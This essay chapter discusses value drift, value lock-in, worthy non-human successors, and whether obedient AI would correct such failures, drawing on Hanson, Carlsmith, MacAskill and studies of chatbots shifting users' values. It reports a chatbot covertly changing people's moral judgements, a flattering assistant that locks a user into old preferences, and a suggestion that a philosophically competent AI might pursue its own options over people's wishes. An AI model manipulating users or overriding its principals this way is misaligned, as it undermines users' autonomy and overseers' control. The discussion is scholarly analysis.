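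## Value drift, value lock-in and non-human successors

People could keep all their influence over a world run by obedient AI and still use it for ends that we would find worthless or cruel. Their values might drift toward those ends without anyone choosing that. Or people might lock in today's values permanently, including the mistaken ones.

### Slavery and falling birth rates

*Value drift* is a change in a society's values that its members did not choose through reflection and might not endorse. In *reflective change*, people revise their values for reasons they would still accept after careful thought. *Value lock-in* occurs when one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time, whether or not those values are right.

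The rejection of slavery is the usual example of reflective change. In Britain in the 1780s and 1790s, campaigners published evidence about conditions on slave ships, the former slave Olaudah Equiano wrote about his life, and hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions. Argument wasn't the only cause. Enslaved people revolted, most successfully in Haiti, and historians still disagree about how much economic interests contributed. But people can endorse a change on reflection even if some of its causes weren't admirable, and hardly anyone who knows the facts about slavery now wants it back.

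The United States also came close to locking in legal protection for slavery. In March 1861, hoping to prevent a civil war, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it. Even if enough had, later generations could have ignored it or fought a war over it. But a government with perfectly obedient machines could have enforced it long after most Americans came to hate slavery.

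Falling fertility is harder to classify. Women worldwide had about five children each in the 1960s and now have a little over two, and in South Korea the average is below one. Much of this happened because women gained schooling, contraception and the power to say no, and most of them would endorse that. But people in rich countries often say in surveys that they would like more children than they have. And although a couple may think carefully before deciding to have one child, nobody chose the combined result of such decisions, which in South Korea is that each generation is less than half the size of the last.

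### A toy calculation

The argument that drift could ruin a future of obedient AI has three premises.

1. Human values have changed greatly over history, and mostly not because of good arguments.
2. AI will speed up such change, and it will add minds that lack the human biology which has so far limited how far values could move.
3. Change that nobody guides has no tendency to preserve what we care about.
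4. So, unless somebody guides it, the future will probably come to hold very little that we care about.

Obedience doesn't help, because systems that do what their operators intend will follow the operators wherever their values go.

An example with invented numbers shows how fast values could drift. Suppose each generation keeps 95 percent of the previous generation's values. After 50 generations, about 8 percent of the original values would remain (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). That would take 1,250 years with human generations of 25 years, but only twelve and a half years if digital minds replaced one another every three months.

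The calculation assumes that every value is equally easy to lose and that lost values never come back. The table relaxes each assumption in turn.

| Assumption | Left after 10 generations | Left after 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Each value has a 5% chance of disappearing per generation | 60% | 8% |
| The same, but 40% of values never disappear | 76% | 45% |
| The same as the first row, but a lost value has a 5% chance of returning per generation | 67% | 50% |

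We can check these figures against history. Fifty generations ago, Charlemagne ruled the Franks. His laws threatened Saxons with death if they refused baptism, and his subjects kept slaves. But these people also loved their children, enjoyed songs and hated being cheated, and Alcuin, a scholar at his court, wrote letters about how much he missed his friends. We surely share more than 8 percent of what they cared about, so the second row looks closer to the truth. Some of the values we've lost since then were well worth losing, but the percentages measure only how much values have changed, so losing forced baptism counts the same as losing friendship would.

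This makes the second half of premise 2 more important than speed. If the durable values last because human babies need years of care and human bodies feel pain, minds without babies or bodies might not share them. But today's AI systems learn from human writing, which is full of parents, pain and friendship. Nobody knows how well values learned that way would last once AI systems mostly learned from one another.

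Premise 3 is too strong, because values that help people survive and cooperate tend to last even if nobody guides the process. The values at risk are those that serve no practical purpose and those that stop serving one when machines take over the work.

### Would human descendants be any better?

Robin Hanson accepts that values have changed enormously, so he doubts that AI deserves special fear. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) attributes some of the fear to prejudice against metal minds and some to what is "simply fear of change", made worse by our ignorance of what future AIs will be like. He argues that our human descendants would also develop values we'd dislike, so anyone who objects to AI on this ground should also object to having descendants.

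Hanson pressed this point on the AI researcher Katja Grace in a recorded conversation, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Grace suggested that people's means change a lot while a core of underlying values, such as enjoying life, stays much the same. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people can't reliably tell which of their own goals are the underlying ones, such as whether they want profit in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to profit. He also expects AIs to inherit many of our values, because they'll sell better if they act as though they have them. Children acquire values in roughly the same way, under pressure to behave as if they already held them.

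Grace said that we have a reason to preserve whatever we value. Hanson asked at what level of generality we should preserve it. Someone might not mind a song disappearing if people still like hip hop, or hip hop disappearing if people still like music, or music disappearing if people enjoy something else that is difficult and expressive. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop.

A person can care about a particular song, more about music, and most about joy. Even if we can't say exactly where a loss becomes serious, it doesn't follow that every loss is trivial.

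Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, examines Hanson's challenge in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill or overthrow us and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims and concludes that the extra fear is mere favouritism towards our own group. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will have values like ours because they will fit into the human economy. He also doubts that laws would keep protecting humans if AIs held most of the hard power.

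Thin success rules out killing and takeover, so only the point about values matters here. Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, that future humans would drift until their world was worthless by our standards, even on reflection. He points out that this gives us a reason to worry about human drift as well, and perhaps to try to influence it, but doesn't make AI drift any less bad.

Hanson's best reply is that we're glad the ancient Greeks didn't decide our values for us. Carlsmith answers that nearly everyone is glad that whatever created them didn't give them different values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they'd be glad we hadn't interfered with their values. He proposes asking whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, after full reflection, that they left us alone. If Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong once we explained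 why, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

Much therefore depends on how the Greeks' values would change on reflection. In another of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected most people from the past to get over the shock and endorse most of our values. Hanson listed things they might never accept, including that we've abandoned their gods, talk back to our elders and put romance before family duty. If Mowshowitz is right, much of the past change in values led where reflection would have led, whatever caused it, and history gives us some reason for hope. If Hanson is right, our own values came from the kind of drift that should worry us. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about trying to control what future people value, and he thinks Hanson is right to connect this with trying to control the values of AIs.

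### Hanson's own worry about drift

Hanson worries about cultural drift, by which he means change that selection doesn't keep in check, whether or not we'd approve of it. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* sets out his argument. The world once had many separate cultures, and those with harmful customs died out or copied their neighbours. It now has far fewer, famine and war rarely destroy any of them, and they change faster than ever from within. So he expects their customs to drift away from what keeps a society going, and he thinks falling fertility shows that this is already happening.

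*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* estimates that we have a bit over half a century's worth of progress left, at past rates, before a shrinking population halts innovation. Digital minds could solve the population problem, and the paper considers whether they would also solve the problem of cultural drift. It argues that selection among digital minds would probably be fierce, because people could copy them faster than the economy grows, and the minds' wages would fall to subsistence. It is less certain that they would have much cultural variety. The paper also argues that humans who fear misaligned AI might control digital minds too tightly for them ever to form their own cultures, and it counts this as a neglected downside of AI safety work.

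Falling fertility has simpler explanations. Fewer children die, children cost more and earn less, and women have better alternatives. Birth rates have fallen in countries as different as Japan, Iran and Italy, which suggests that people are responding to similar conditions at least as much as it suggests random drift. Groups that keep having large families will also make up a growing share of the population, although that could take centuries.

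Even if Hanson is right about fertility, selection does not reliably preserve what we care about. Slave-owning societies flourished for thousands of years, and a culture can be excellent at surviving and still be horrible to live in. Poverty severe enough to destroy badly adapted societies is also a serious harm, even if it keeps the remaining cultures well adapted. Hanson's remedy for drift therefore creates the risk that competition will remove the things that make life worth living.

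### Competition, and nobody left to enjoy it

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known description of that danger. He imagines a "Disneyland without children", a society with technology far more intricate than ours and an extraordinarily productive economy, but no conscious beings to benefit from them.

Competition could produce a world where machines that feel nothing have replaced conscious workers, even if nobody wants that and every machine obeys its owner. One owner might replace a conscious worker with a cheaper machine, and a rival might then do the same to keep up. This is an extreme case of the race Bostrom described in 2002 between hobbyists and their more productive rivals, with consciousness as the hobby.

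Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a milder case in detail. An *em* is a software copy of a particular human brain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an em costs 2 dollars an hour to run and its work sells for 40. Anyone who makes another copy gains 38 dollars an hour, so people keep making copies until an hour of em work sells for little more than 2 dollars. Employers would mostly copy the few hundred most productive people. Ems would work for most of their waking hours, and any em who insisted on long holidays would lose work to a copy of someone who didn't.

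Hanson's ems are recognisably human. They have friends and lovers, tell jokes and take pride in their work. Ordinary humans who own enough capital can retire comfortably. Hanson doesn't present this future as a nightmare, and an objective list theorist might find much to admire in it, though not the ems' poverty or long working hours.

Whether non-human successors would be conscious matters a great deal morally, and we don't know whether competition would preserve consciousness. If intelligent minds need feelings to function, the most productive minds will have them. If a cheaper design can do the same work without feelings, nothing in the market will protect them. Grace told Hanson that a process with no experience, just trying to make a number go up, seemed bad to her. Hanson thought customers would pay at least 5 percent more for assistants and cooks who really felt something. Grace suspected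 that some people would prefer the ones who didn't. That seems plausible for cleaners and drivers, since customers who worry about exploiting somebody might be relieved that the worker had no feelings.

Competition could also change human preferences. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a model of an AI assistant that acts morally by limiting what its user can do. Other people can then trust the user, so *conditional cooperators*, who cooperate when they expect others to, start cooperating. But in the model this gives selfish people a material advantage, and conditional cooperators become rarer until nobody uses the assistant. When people can refuse to deal with each other, cooperation can survive without this effect, although other outcomes of the model still favour selfish people. This is only a model, but it shows how well-behaved AI might gradually reduce the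 human decency that made people want it.

### Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000

People who see such pressures coming may use AI to protect their values from change. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, describes how this could happen even in a world where AI hasn't taken over, power is still spread among many people, everyone has enough to live on, and no government dictates how AI may affect people's beliefs.

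A pastor asks an AI system what AI will mean for his congregation. It says they will probably lose their faith unless they use AI to defend it. When he asks how, it recommends filtering everything the children read, preparing them for doubts, and monitoring them constantly. Parents can already try this, but it is exhausting, and children from closed communities often struggle to find work later. AI would do the labour, and nobody would need a job. It could write thousands of gripping novels with approved morals and teach calculus very well without mentioning evolution. If medicine also stopped ageing, the same elders might still be in charge and teaching young-Earth creationism a thousand years later.

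The parents in this story have a sensible reason to seal off their children. Shlegeris expects the outside world to become dangerous, with AI-made entertainment and propaganda tuned to capture each person's attention. A parent who lets a child roam freely in it may expose her to something worse than mistaken beliefs about geology. Atheists, nationalists or vegans could seal off their children just as thoroughly as Christians could.

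Optimists reply that people who thought carefully would want their beliefs to follow the evidence. Shlegeris thinks that most people, if they had to choose, would keep a belief central to their identity and give up the principle that they should believe what they would believe if they were wiser. He may be too pessimistic, since many people have rejected what they were taught and left strict religious communities despite great personal loss. But they had first met somebody who disagreed with those teachings, and AI could prevent such meetings.

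### Could early choices really last?

One closed congregation would be sad for its children but wouldn't decide the future. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that choices made this century could decide it. He expects events this century to remove about a third of our uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, and most of that reduction to come from events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

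MacAskill's clearest mechanism for value lock-in is an AI-enforced constitution. A world government would train an AI system to understand and enforce the constitution, give it control of police and military robots, and store copies in many places. The working copies' goals might shift as they learn, so the government would regularly have the original check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman claim that institutions like this could competently pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

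Values could become locked in even without a dictator. Parents might choose their children's moral beliefs in advance, or people might edit their own brains so they could never doubt their religion or party. If ageing ended, the first people to hold power could keep it. And if settled star systems were easy to defend, whoever reached them first could hold them indefinitely.

One objection is that people have always tried to make their values permanent and have nearly always failed. Some of MacAskill's own examples support this. Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass, but Parliament made it legal again in 1791. Pol Pot reportedly told his party to purify itself in 1978, and the Vietnamese army drove him from power within months. MacAskill replies that such projects fail because rulers die, make mistakes, or face foreign armies and new inventions, and that advanced technology could remove each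 of these causes. Past failures therefore don't rule out permanent values in the future.

He adds that a government wouldn't need a permanent system from the start. If it were secure for 10 years, it could use them to become secure for 20 more, then 40, and so on, which he calls *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose, for illustration, that the government has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period. It would then have about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or just over ten thousand years, and about a 17 percent chance of lasting a million years. If it instead faced a constant one percent risk every year, it would almost certainly be gone within a thousand years. Escape velocity could therefore make a regime last a very long time, but permanent control would require the risk in each successive period to keep falling towards zero.

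Value lock-in seems possible for a single world power with no rivals and no new technology left to discover, but much less likely while several powers compete. Preventing any one group from dominating the world would therefore reduce the risk of lock-in, but it would preserve the competition that drives value drift.

Protecting against one danger can also worsen the other on the scale of one person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models an assistant that learns a user's preferences and stays faithful to them. As the user comes to trust it, she relies on it more and gives it more influence, and it then holds her to the preferences she had when it learned them. The paper calls this a *trust trap*. A flattering assistant makes it worse, because she may never notice that her preferences have moved away from the ones it learned. If designers let the assistant freely update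 its model of her values, it may end up changing her values too.

We could try to protect the ways people change their minds while leaving the conclusions open. Laws might guarantee free debate, give children contact with outsiders, and put expiry dates on anything that is hard to repeal. The American Constitution, for example, protected the slave trade from amendment only until 1808, and Congress banned the import of slaves as soon as it could. Free debate is itself a value, so protecting it for ever would also be lock-in. It would at least help people discover their other mistakes, although Shlegeris's pastor would still regard it as an attack on his faith.

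### Do language models already narrow people's values?

If AI speeds up value drift or causes lock-in, early signs might appear among the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. Researchers have found some effects on individuals, but so far have little evidence that whole populations are converging.

Chatbots can change people's moral judgements when instructed to. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong. They rated how wrong various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. A chatbot then tried to shift their ratings without telling them. Where people had started lenient, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and stood at 4.7 two weeks later. Where they had started strict, it fell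 from 7.5 to 7.1 and then 7.0. Ratings hardly changed after chats with a neutral chatbot, which people found as likable and convincing as the persuasive one.

The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which is a weakness because extreme ratings tend to move that way by chance when people rate something twice. Ratings of the neutral scenarios started near the middle, so they couldn't show this effect. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled it out, but a better design would have pushed some people away from the middle.

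*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested chatbots in conditions closer to ordinary use, where most aren't secretly designed to change people's morals. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything, and the others read a fixed text written by AI. All three chatbots moved people towards personal values, such as achievement, and away from social ones, such as caring for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than among those who read the text. It had almost disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI. People's values and advice did not become detectably more alike.

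*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found even less. In its 266-person experiment on debating controversial topics with a chatbot that had its own opinions, participants' views barely changed.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) is more relevant here because it tests whether chatbots change people's views in the way that careful discussion does. It compares the effects of talking to six language models with those of *deliberative polls*, in which ordinary citizens study an issue and discuss it together. It reports an association between the two, which is probably stronger than it appears because the data are noisy. To that extent, the models' influence resembles reflective change. But the six models also changed people's views in very similar ways, so switching to another company's chatbot may not change the influence on a user. If all six models had the same blind spot, many of their users could acquire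 it too.

Language models seem to write with less variety than people. *Argument Collapse* (2026) found that they use a smaller range of arguments and a more fixed structure than human authors in public debates. A review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), warns that this could make what people say and think less diverse, especially as developers train new models on text written by older ones. It also notes that much about this is still unknown.

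The most ambitious attempt to study that loop is by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their mathematical model, people try to estimate some unknown quantity from their own noisy observations. They also consult an AI, which forms its view by combining theirs. Each person treats the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats her own. Let *N* be the number of people plus the one AI, let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's view, and let *λ*₂ be the weight each person gives to the AI's. An old opinion that travels to the AI and back is multiplied in weight by

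(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

In the model, everyone eventually reaches the truth if the number of people multiplied by the two weights is 1 or less. If the product is more than 1, old opinions outweigh new evidence and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people, the product is 1 when both weights are 0.1 and 4 when both are 0.2. The people in the model never realise that the AI is repeating them, but real users might.

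Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 artificial people discussed topics such as population decline with an AI authority. The group always ended up near one extreme. But this is weak evidence about humans, because the artificial people were copies of a small language model that was told how far to trust the authority.

Finally, they analysed hundreds of thousands of real conversations with ChatGPT models, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. Over about a year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Variety tended to turn downwards when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active users, the estimated effect of updates was a loss of variety in all six versions of the test, but it was statistically significant in only two. Other changes at the same time could have caused the drops. The analysis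 also measured the variety of concepts people mention rather than the variety of their opinions, and two people who write only about abortion can disagree completely. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence.

These studies cover minutes, weeks or at most about a year. People who have had AI tutors since infancy might be affected much more deeply, or they might learn to argue with them. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for years and compare those who use different models, or none.

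### Worthy successors

In the most extreme kind of value change, those who hold the values are no longer human. This could happen without violence. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and ten billion people would have fewer than ten descendants after thirty generations. Meanwhile, digital minds could have taken over science, art and government with everyone's consent.

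Some people would regard this as a good outcome if the successors were worthy. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in 1988 and was happy to think of them as our heirs. On this view, it matters that somebody loves, discovers and enjoys things, but whether they are human matters no more than their nationality. Carlsmith notes that even people who are very afraid of AI often agree that silicon minds can matter morally. They object to successors who would fill the universe with things of no value.

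Worthy successors would therefore need more than intelligence. They would have to be conscious, since otherwise there would be no one to benefit from the civilization they built, which Bostrom compares to a Disneyland without children. They would also need lives worth living and values that we'd admire on reflection. We have no reliable test for consciousness in machines, and a system trained on human writing could describe feelings eloquently whether or not it had any.

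MacAskill's essay shows that the value of preventing human extinction depends heavily on how we value the civilisations that might succeed us. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at about 50 percent. If either civilisation would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75 percent less than it first appears. People who find this conclusion outrageous probably care about something other than the total amount of value in the universe.

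The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of loyalty in *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and thought a human who helped them would be something like a traitor. We can side with humans without believing that they matter more to the universe. Hanson regards such loyalty as one kind of partiality among many, and wonders why it should outrank the rest. The obvious answer is that, for most people, loyalty to humanity includes loyalty to their own families.

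Samuel Scheffler gives a further reason in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asks us to imagine that everyone becomes infertile, so that nobody dies early but no one else is born. He thinks many people would lose heart, because much of what we do makes sense only as part of a human story that continues after us. Worthy successors might preserve some of that. A mathematician could be glad that somebody would extend her theorem. A woman who has spent her life keeping Welsh alive for people to speak to their children would find less comfort in such successors, unless they also wanted to speak Welsh to theirs.

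These reasons show that replacing people against their will would be wrong, even if their replacements were happier. They're weaker if the last humans freely choose to have no children and are content with their choice. Someone who values the human lineage for itself can still call that a great loss, but it is hard to say who would have been wronged.

We may not have to choose between humans and digital successors, since a civilisation with room for trillions of digital minds could easily keep room for humans too. Nor do we have to decide soon. Grace asked Hanson whether we could delay, to gain more control over what future minds will value. He doubted that this would make a difference, arguing that people in 1960 wouldn't have learned much about computers by thinking about them for twenty years before building any. This is a fair objection to waiting for philosophy alone to settle the matter.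 But successors who feel nothing would have no reason to bring us back, while surviving humans could still create successors later, when they know more about which minds are conscious.

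## Whether well-aligned AI would correct these failures

People in a world of obedient AI could put off other hard decisions too, and correct their mistakes as they found them. If life had come to feel pointless, or ordinary people had lost their influence, people could ask AI advisers more capable than any before them what to do. This is probably the best general reason to doubt that thin success could go badly for long.

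### The correction objection

1. People would notice that something was seriously wrong.
2. They would want to fix it.
3. They would agree on a remedy.
4. Aligned AI would be able to supply the remedy.
5. So a serious failure is unlikely to last.

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if people lose their influence slowly, they can watch it happening, understand it much better than we can now, and use powerful AI to help. A sudden takeover, by contrast, may not be apparent until it is too late to respond. He infers that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

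Suppose, with invented numbers, that each premise has an 80 percent chance of holding in any given decade, provided the earlier ones hold. All four would hold in about 41 percent of decades. If the decades were independent, the chance that people would correct nothing in a century would be about half a percent. But they wouldn't be independent if the same obstacle came back every time, since a society that can't see an injustice in 2100 may be no better at seeing it in 2190. So the objection works well against failures that come from bad luck or inattention, but not against those that stop people from correcting them.

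Some remedies also have a deadline. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of agreements to share power, which are feasible only before advanced AI arrives. People may agree to share power while they don't know who will gain it, but someone who already has it is unlikely to agree.

### Failures that nobody reports

People can tell when they feel useless, and citizens discover that they have lost their influence when they try to use it. Wasted potential and value drift are harder to notice, because people judge their world by the values they have ended up with. Hardly anyone would ask for a remedy in a desired dystopia, because most of its inhabitants want to live that way.

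Past societies often learned about their wrongs from the victims. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that oppressed groups won better treatment by arguing, protesting and striking. Chickens can't do this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Companies could build digital minds that never complain, even when they are wronged.

An AI adviser could speak up for such victims, but only if it raised matters its user hadn't asked about. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), the host, Robert Wiblin, suggests that many people would find it creepy if an assistant weighed their requests against a plan to make them better people, especially if they disliked its makers' philosophy. MacAskill responds by describing a range of possible AI characters, from one that its owner can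 use like a hammer, for harmless or violent ends, to one with goals entirely its own. He wants an AI between these extremes that would encourage people to consider others and reflect on their values without promoting one moral view.

Thin success guarantees only that AI does what its operators intend. Operators can want AI to tell them unwelcome truths, as some kings wanted from the frank counsellors they employed. But in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects AI companies to prefer models whose moral judgements are predictable, uncontroversial and close to the status quo. An adviser like that in Bristol in 1750 would have said little against the slave trade.

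### People who prefer not to know

Even people who knew about a failure might not want to fix it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present, but suspects that after countless years of ethical reflection they would no longer give their partner's interests special weight. Most of us would still buy the present. Explaining to people why they should fix a failure might not help either. If a superhuman mind needed the equivalent of a million years to reach a conclusion, convincing us of it might be like convincing a Sumerian priest that online privacy matters.

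Great wealth might make people more generous. A tenth house adds much less to its owner's life than the first did, while saving a tenth child does as much good as saving the first. So anyone with even a weak wish to do good should eventually, if they get rich enough, spend most of their money on it. But billionaires give away only about 6 percent of what their wealth could earn. MacAskill and Moorhouse put that wealth at about 16 trillion dollars, which would bring in 800 billion a year at a real return of 5 percent, and billionaires give away about 50 billion a year. Selfish wishes can also be unlimited, since someone might want more and more galaxies just to own more than a rival.

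If power has become concentrated, a few people will decide whether to correct these failures. MacAskill told Wiblin that absolute rulers are less likely to improve their values, because people tend to do so when they deal with others who can contradict them. Someone who owns a million digital workers also has an obvious reason not to ask whether they object to their work.

### Moral convergence

Even if most people want whatever is best, they still have to agree on what that is. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most hopeful possibility *WAM-convergence* (widespread, accurate and motivational), in which most people with power come to hold the right moral view and act on it. This could make even a narrow target reachable. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed for flight.

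Current moral agreement may be weak evidence that people would converge on the same values after more reflection. People agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but much of this agreement is about things that are useful for almost any goal, so it may end once everybody has plenty of them. Attitudes to slavery and to women have improved, but we call such changes progress partly because we hold the values they produced. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now could move far apart as they do more.

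MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, the truth may be so strange that people won't act on it or will avoid learning it. If morality depends on what each of us would value after reflection, people are more likely to care about the answer but less likely to reach the same one. Even two convinced utilitarians might disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best. These problems matter most to someone who thinks only a narrow range of futures is any good, while rough agreement may be enough for anyone with less strict standards.

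### Trade between groups with different values

People who never come to agree on values can still make deals. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that groups with different values may each expect to get more of what they want by compromising than by fighting for all of it. AI could make compromise much easier by finding deals that suit both sides and enforcing them so that neither side can break them.

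In MacAskill and Moorhouse's clearest example, one group wants a happy, free civilisation in the Milky Way, and a second, utilitarian group wants as much wellbeing as possible anywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first group owns 99 percent of every galaxy and doesn't care what happens outside the Milky Way. The utilitarians own the other 1 percent, and they offer their share of the Milky Way in exchange for the first group's share of all the other galaxies. The first group then has everything it wanted, and the utilitarians have about 20 billion galaxies, though they started with only 1 percent of the total.

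Two groups can also use the same resources to satisfy both their values. For example, hedonists and people who prize wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise. But suppose two religions each want as much worship as possible for their own god, and neither accepts joint worship. One can gain a temple only if the other loses one, so no deal can make both better off.

| Groups | How much of its ideal each gets without a deal | With the best deal |
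|---|---|---|
| Milky Way civilisation; wellbeing anywhere | 99% and 1% | 100% and almost 100% |
| Bliss; wisdom | 50% and 50% | perhaps 90% and 90% |
| Rival gods | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |

The Milky Way deal depends on the first group not caring what happens in the rest of the universe. Its members might refuse if they would hate to see distant galaxies full of identical blissful minds. A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* thinks a deal may be possible between people who want a recognisably human future and people who want a radically different one. But each side might also object to what the other did with its share.

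Threats can leave everyone worse off than if they had never bargained. Suppose Bob's resources will produce 50 units of good by his standards. He cares about animals, but Alice doesn't. Using few of her own resources, she can cause animal suffering that he counts as a loss of 20 units, and she threatens to do so unless he gives her resources worth 15. If he gives in, he keeps 35. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he has 30. Giving in looks better, but it encourages more blackmail, and either way he is worse off than if he had never met Alice. He could commit himself never to give in, but this protects the animals only if she believes him. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked into threats in depth, and they aren't sure that all groups would accept a legal system that prevented threats.

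A majority could also ban what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelics, which a hedonist might see as bans on the best things money can buy.

MacAskill once thought that a future in which we survive would achieve, on average, less than 1 percent of its possible value. Arguments like these raised his estimate to about 10 percent, and further analysis lowered it to between 5 and 10 percent. The estimate isn't higher partly because groups whose ideals need unlimited resources usually have little to offer one another.

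### Why AI might be worse at philosophy than at engineering

AI could probably provide many of the remedies for these failures. If a society had decided to share power more widely, for example, AI could design the taxes and voting rules to do it. But some failures are mistakes about what is worth wanting, which better engineering won't correct.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that a good outcome from AI may depend on hard philosophical problems. Every way he can find of dealing with them looks difficult. People could work out how philosophical reasoning succeeds (*metaphilosophy*) and build that into AI. They could have AI infer what idealised humans would conclude. They could keep the world stable while they work on the problems, which he expects to take at least a hundred years and possibly thousands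 or millions. Or they could build AI that accepts human correction and rely on humans to get the philosophy right.

The last approach is closest to thin success, and Dai doubts it would work. Companies compete for users, so their AI will have to satisfy people who don't care about getting philosophy right. Even an AI that checks with its user before acting might distort the user's values through the questions it asks. If the AI obeys its maker instead of its user, the maker gains a dangerous amount of power.

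Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that an AI that accepts correction could help with metaphilosophy. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is a philosophical problem, so an AI that was bad at philosophy wouldn't be much help. Shah didn't see why AI should be bad at philosophy. He suggested that humans are only just capable of it, so machines might have more room to improve on us there than in technology.

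The best reason to expect AI to lag in philosophy is that philosophical answers are hard to check. Engineers can see whether a bridge stands up, and developers can train AI on results like that. A civilisation with a wrong theory of wellbeing may never get such clear evidence of its mistake.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, accepts this difficulty but thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AI that answers important moral questions correctly. In what he calls the escalating ladder plan, human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the resulting systems would grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. In another plan, which he credits to Carl Shulman, developers would train AI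 systems to follow different rules of reasoning, test them on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and trust the most accurate ones on moral questions.

The ladder might produce AI that is good at impressing philosophers rather than at finding the truth. Moorhouse told Adelstein on a Forethought podcast that he doubted it would work well enough. Shulman's plan could select systems that forecast very well but have bad moral intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting conclusions that several methods agree on, but systems that learned from the same human writing might all make the same mistake.

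*A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* suggests that a philosophically competent AI should be very unsure what is right, so it might try to keep its own options open instead of serving people's present wishes. Training it to obey could then suppress or distort its philosophical reasoning. In that case, the obedience that thin success guarantees would make premise 4 less likely to hold.

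How much this matters depends on how good a future we want. A commenter suggested to Dai that a pretty good future might need much less philosophy than the best one. Dai granted a significant chance of this but didn't think we should rely on it. The commenter is probably right about people's health, comfort and friendships. The treatment of digital minds is more worrying, because a mistake about how to treat them could harm more beings than have ever lived.

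### Viatopia

If we don't know which future would be best, we could aim for a position from which people are likely to find out. MacAskill calls this *viatopia*, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as an intermediate stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future". Like thin success, viatopia would bring abundance and little risk of catastrophe. Society would also be able to avoid war, keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and help better arguments win.

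Utopians design a perfect society and aim straight for it. MacAskill thinks our descendants would find any utopia we designed today abhorrent, as we do many older ones. At the other extreme is what Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", which means solving the most urgent problems one by one without any larger plan. MacAskill objects that AI will bring many huge problems at once, and that this approach can't tell us whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom. He compares viatopia to the American constitutional convention, which settled how people would make decisions more than what they would decide. (It settled some outcomes too, such as the temporary protection of the slave trade.)

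Forethought's practical proposals include these measures, though MacAskill expects many of his ideas to prove misguided or even harmful:

- require AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and have armed forces use AI from several providers
- delay space settlement and large claims to resources in space
- give major new laws and institutions expiry dates, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did by starting with interim agreements
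- slow down the period when AI rapidly improves AI
- train AI to have good moral character as well as to accept correction
- start discussing the economic and political rights of digital beings now
- adopt better voting methods, and use AI to help voters understand the issues
- have an independent agency rate AI models on how well they help users form true beliefs and make good decisions
- prevent disasters that would kill billions without ending humanity
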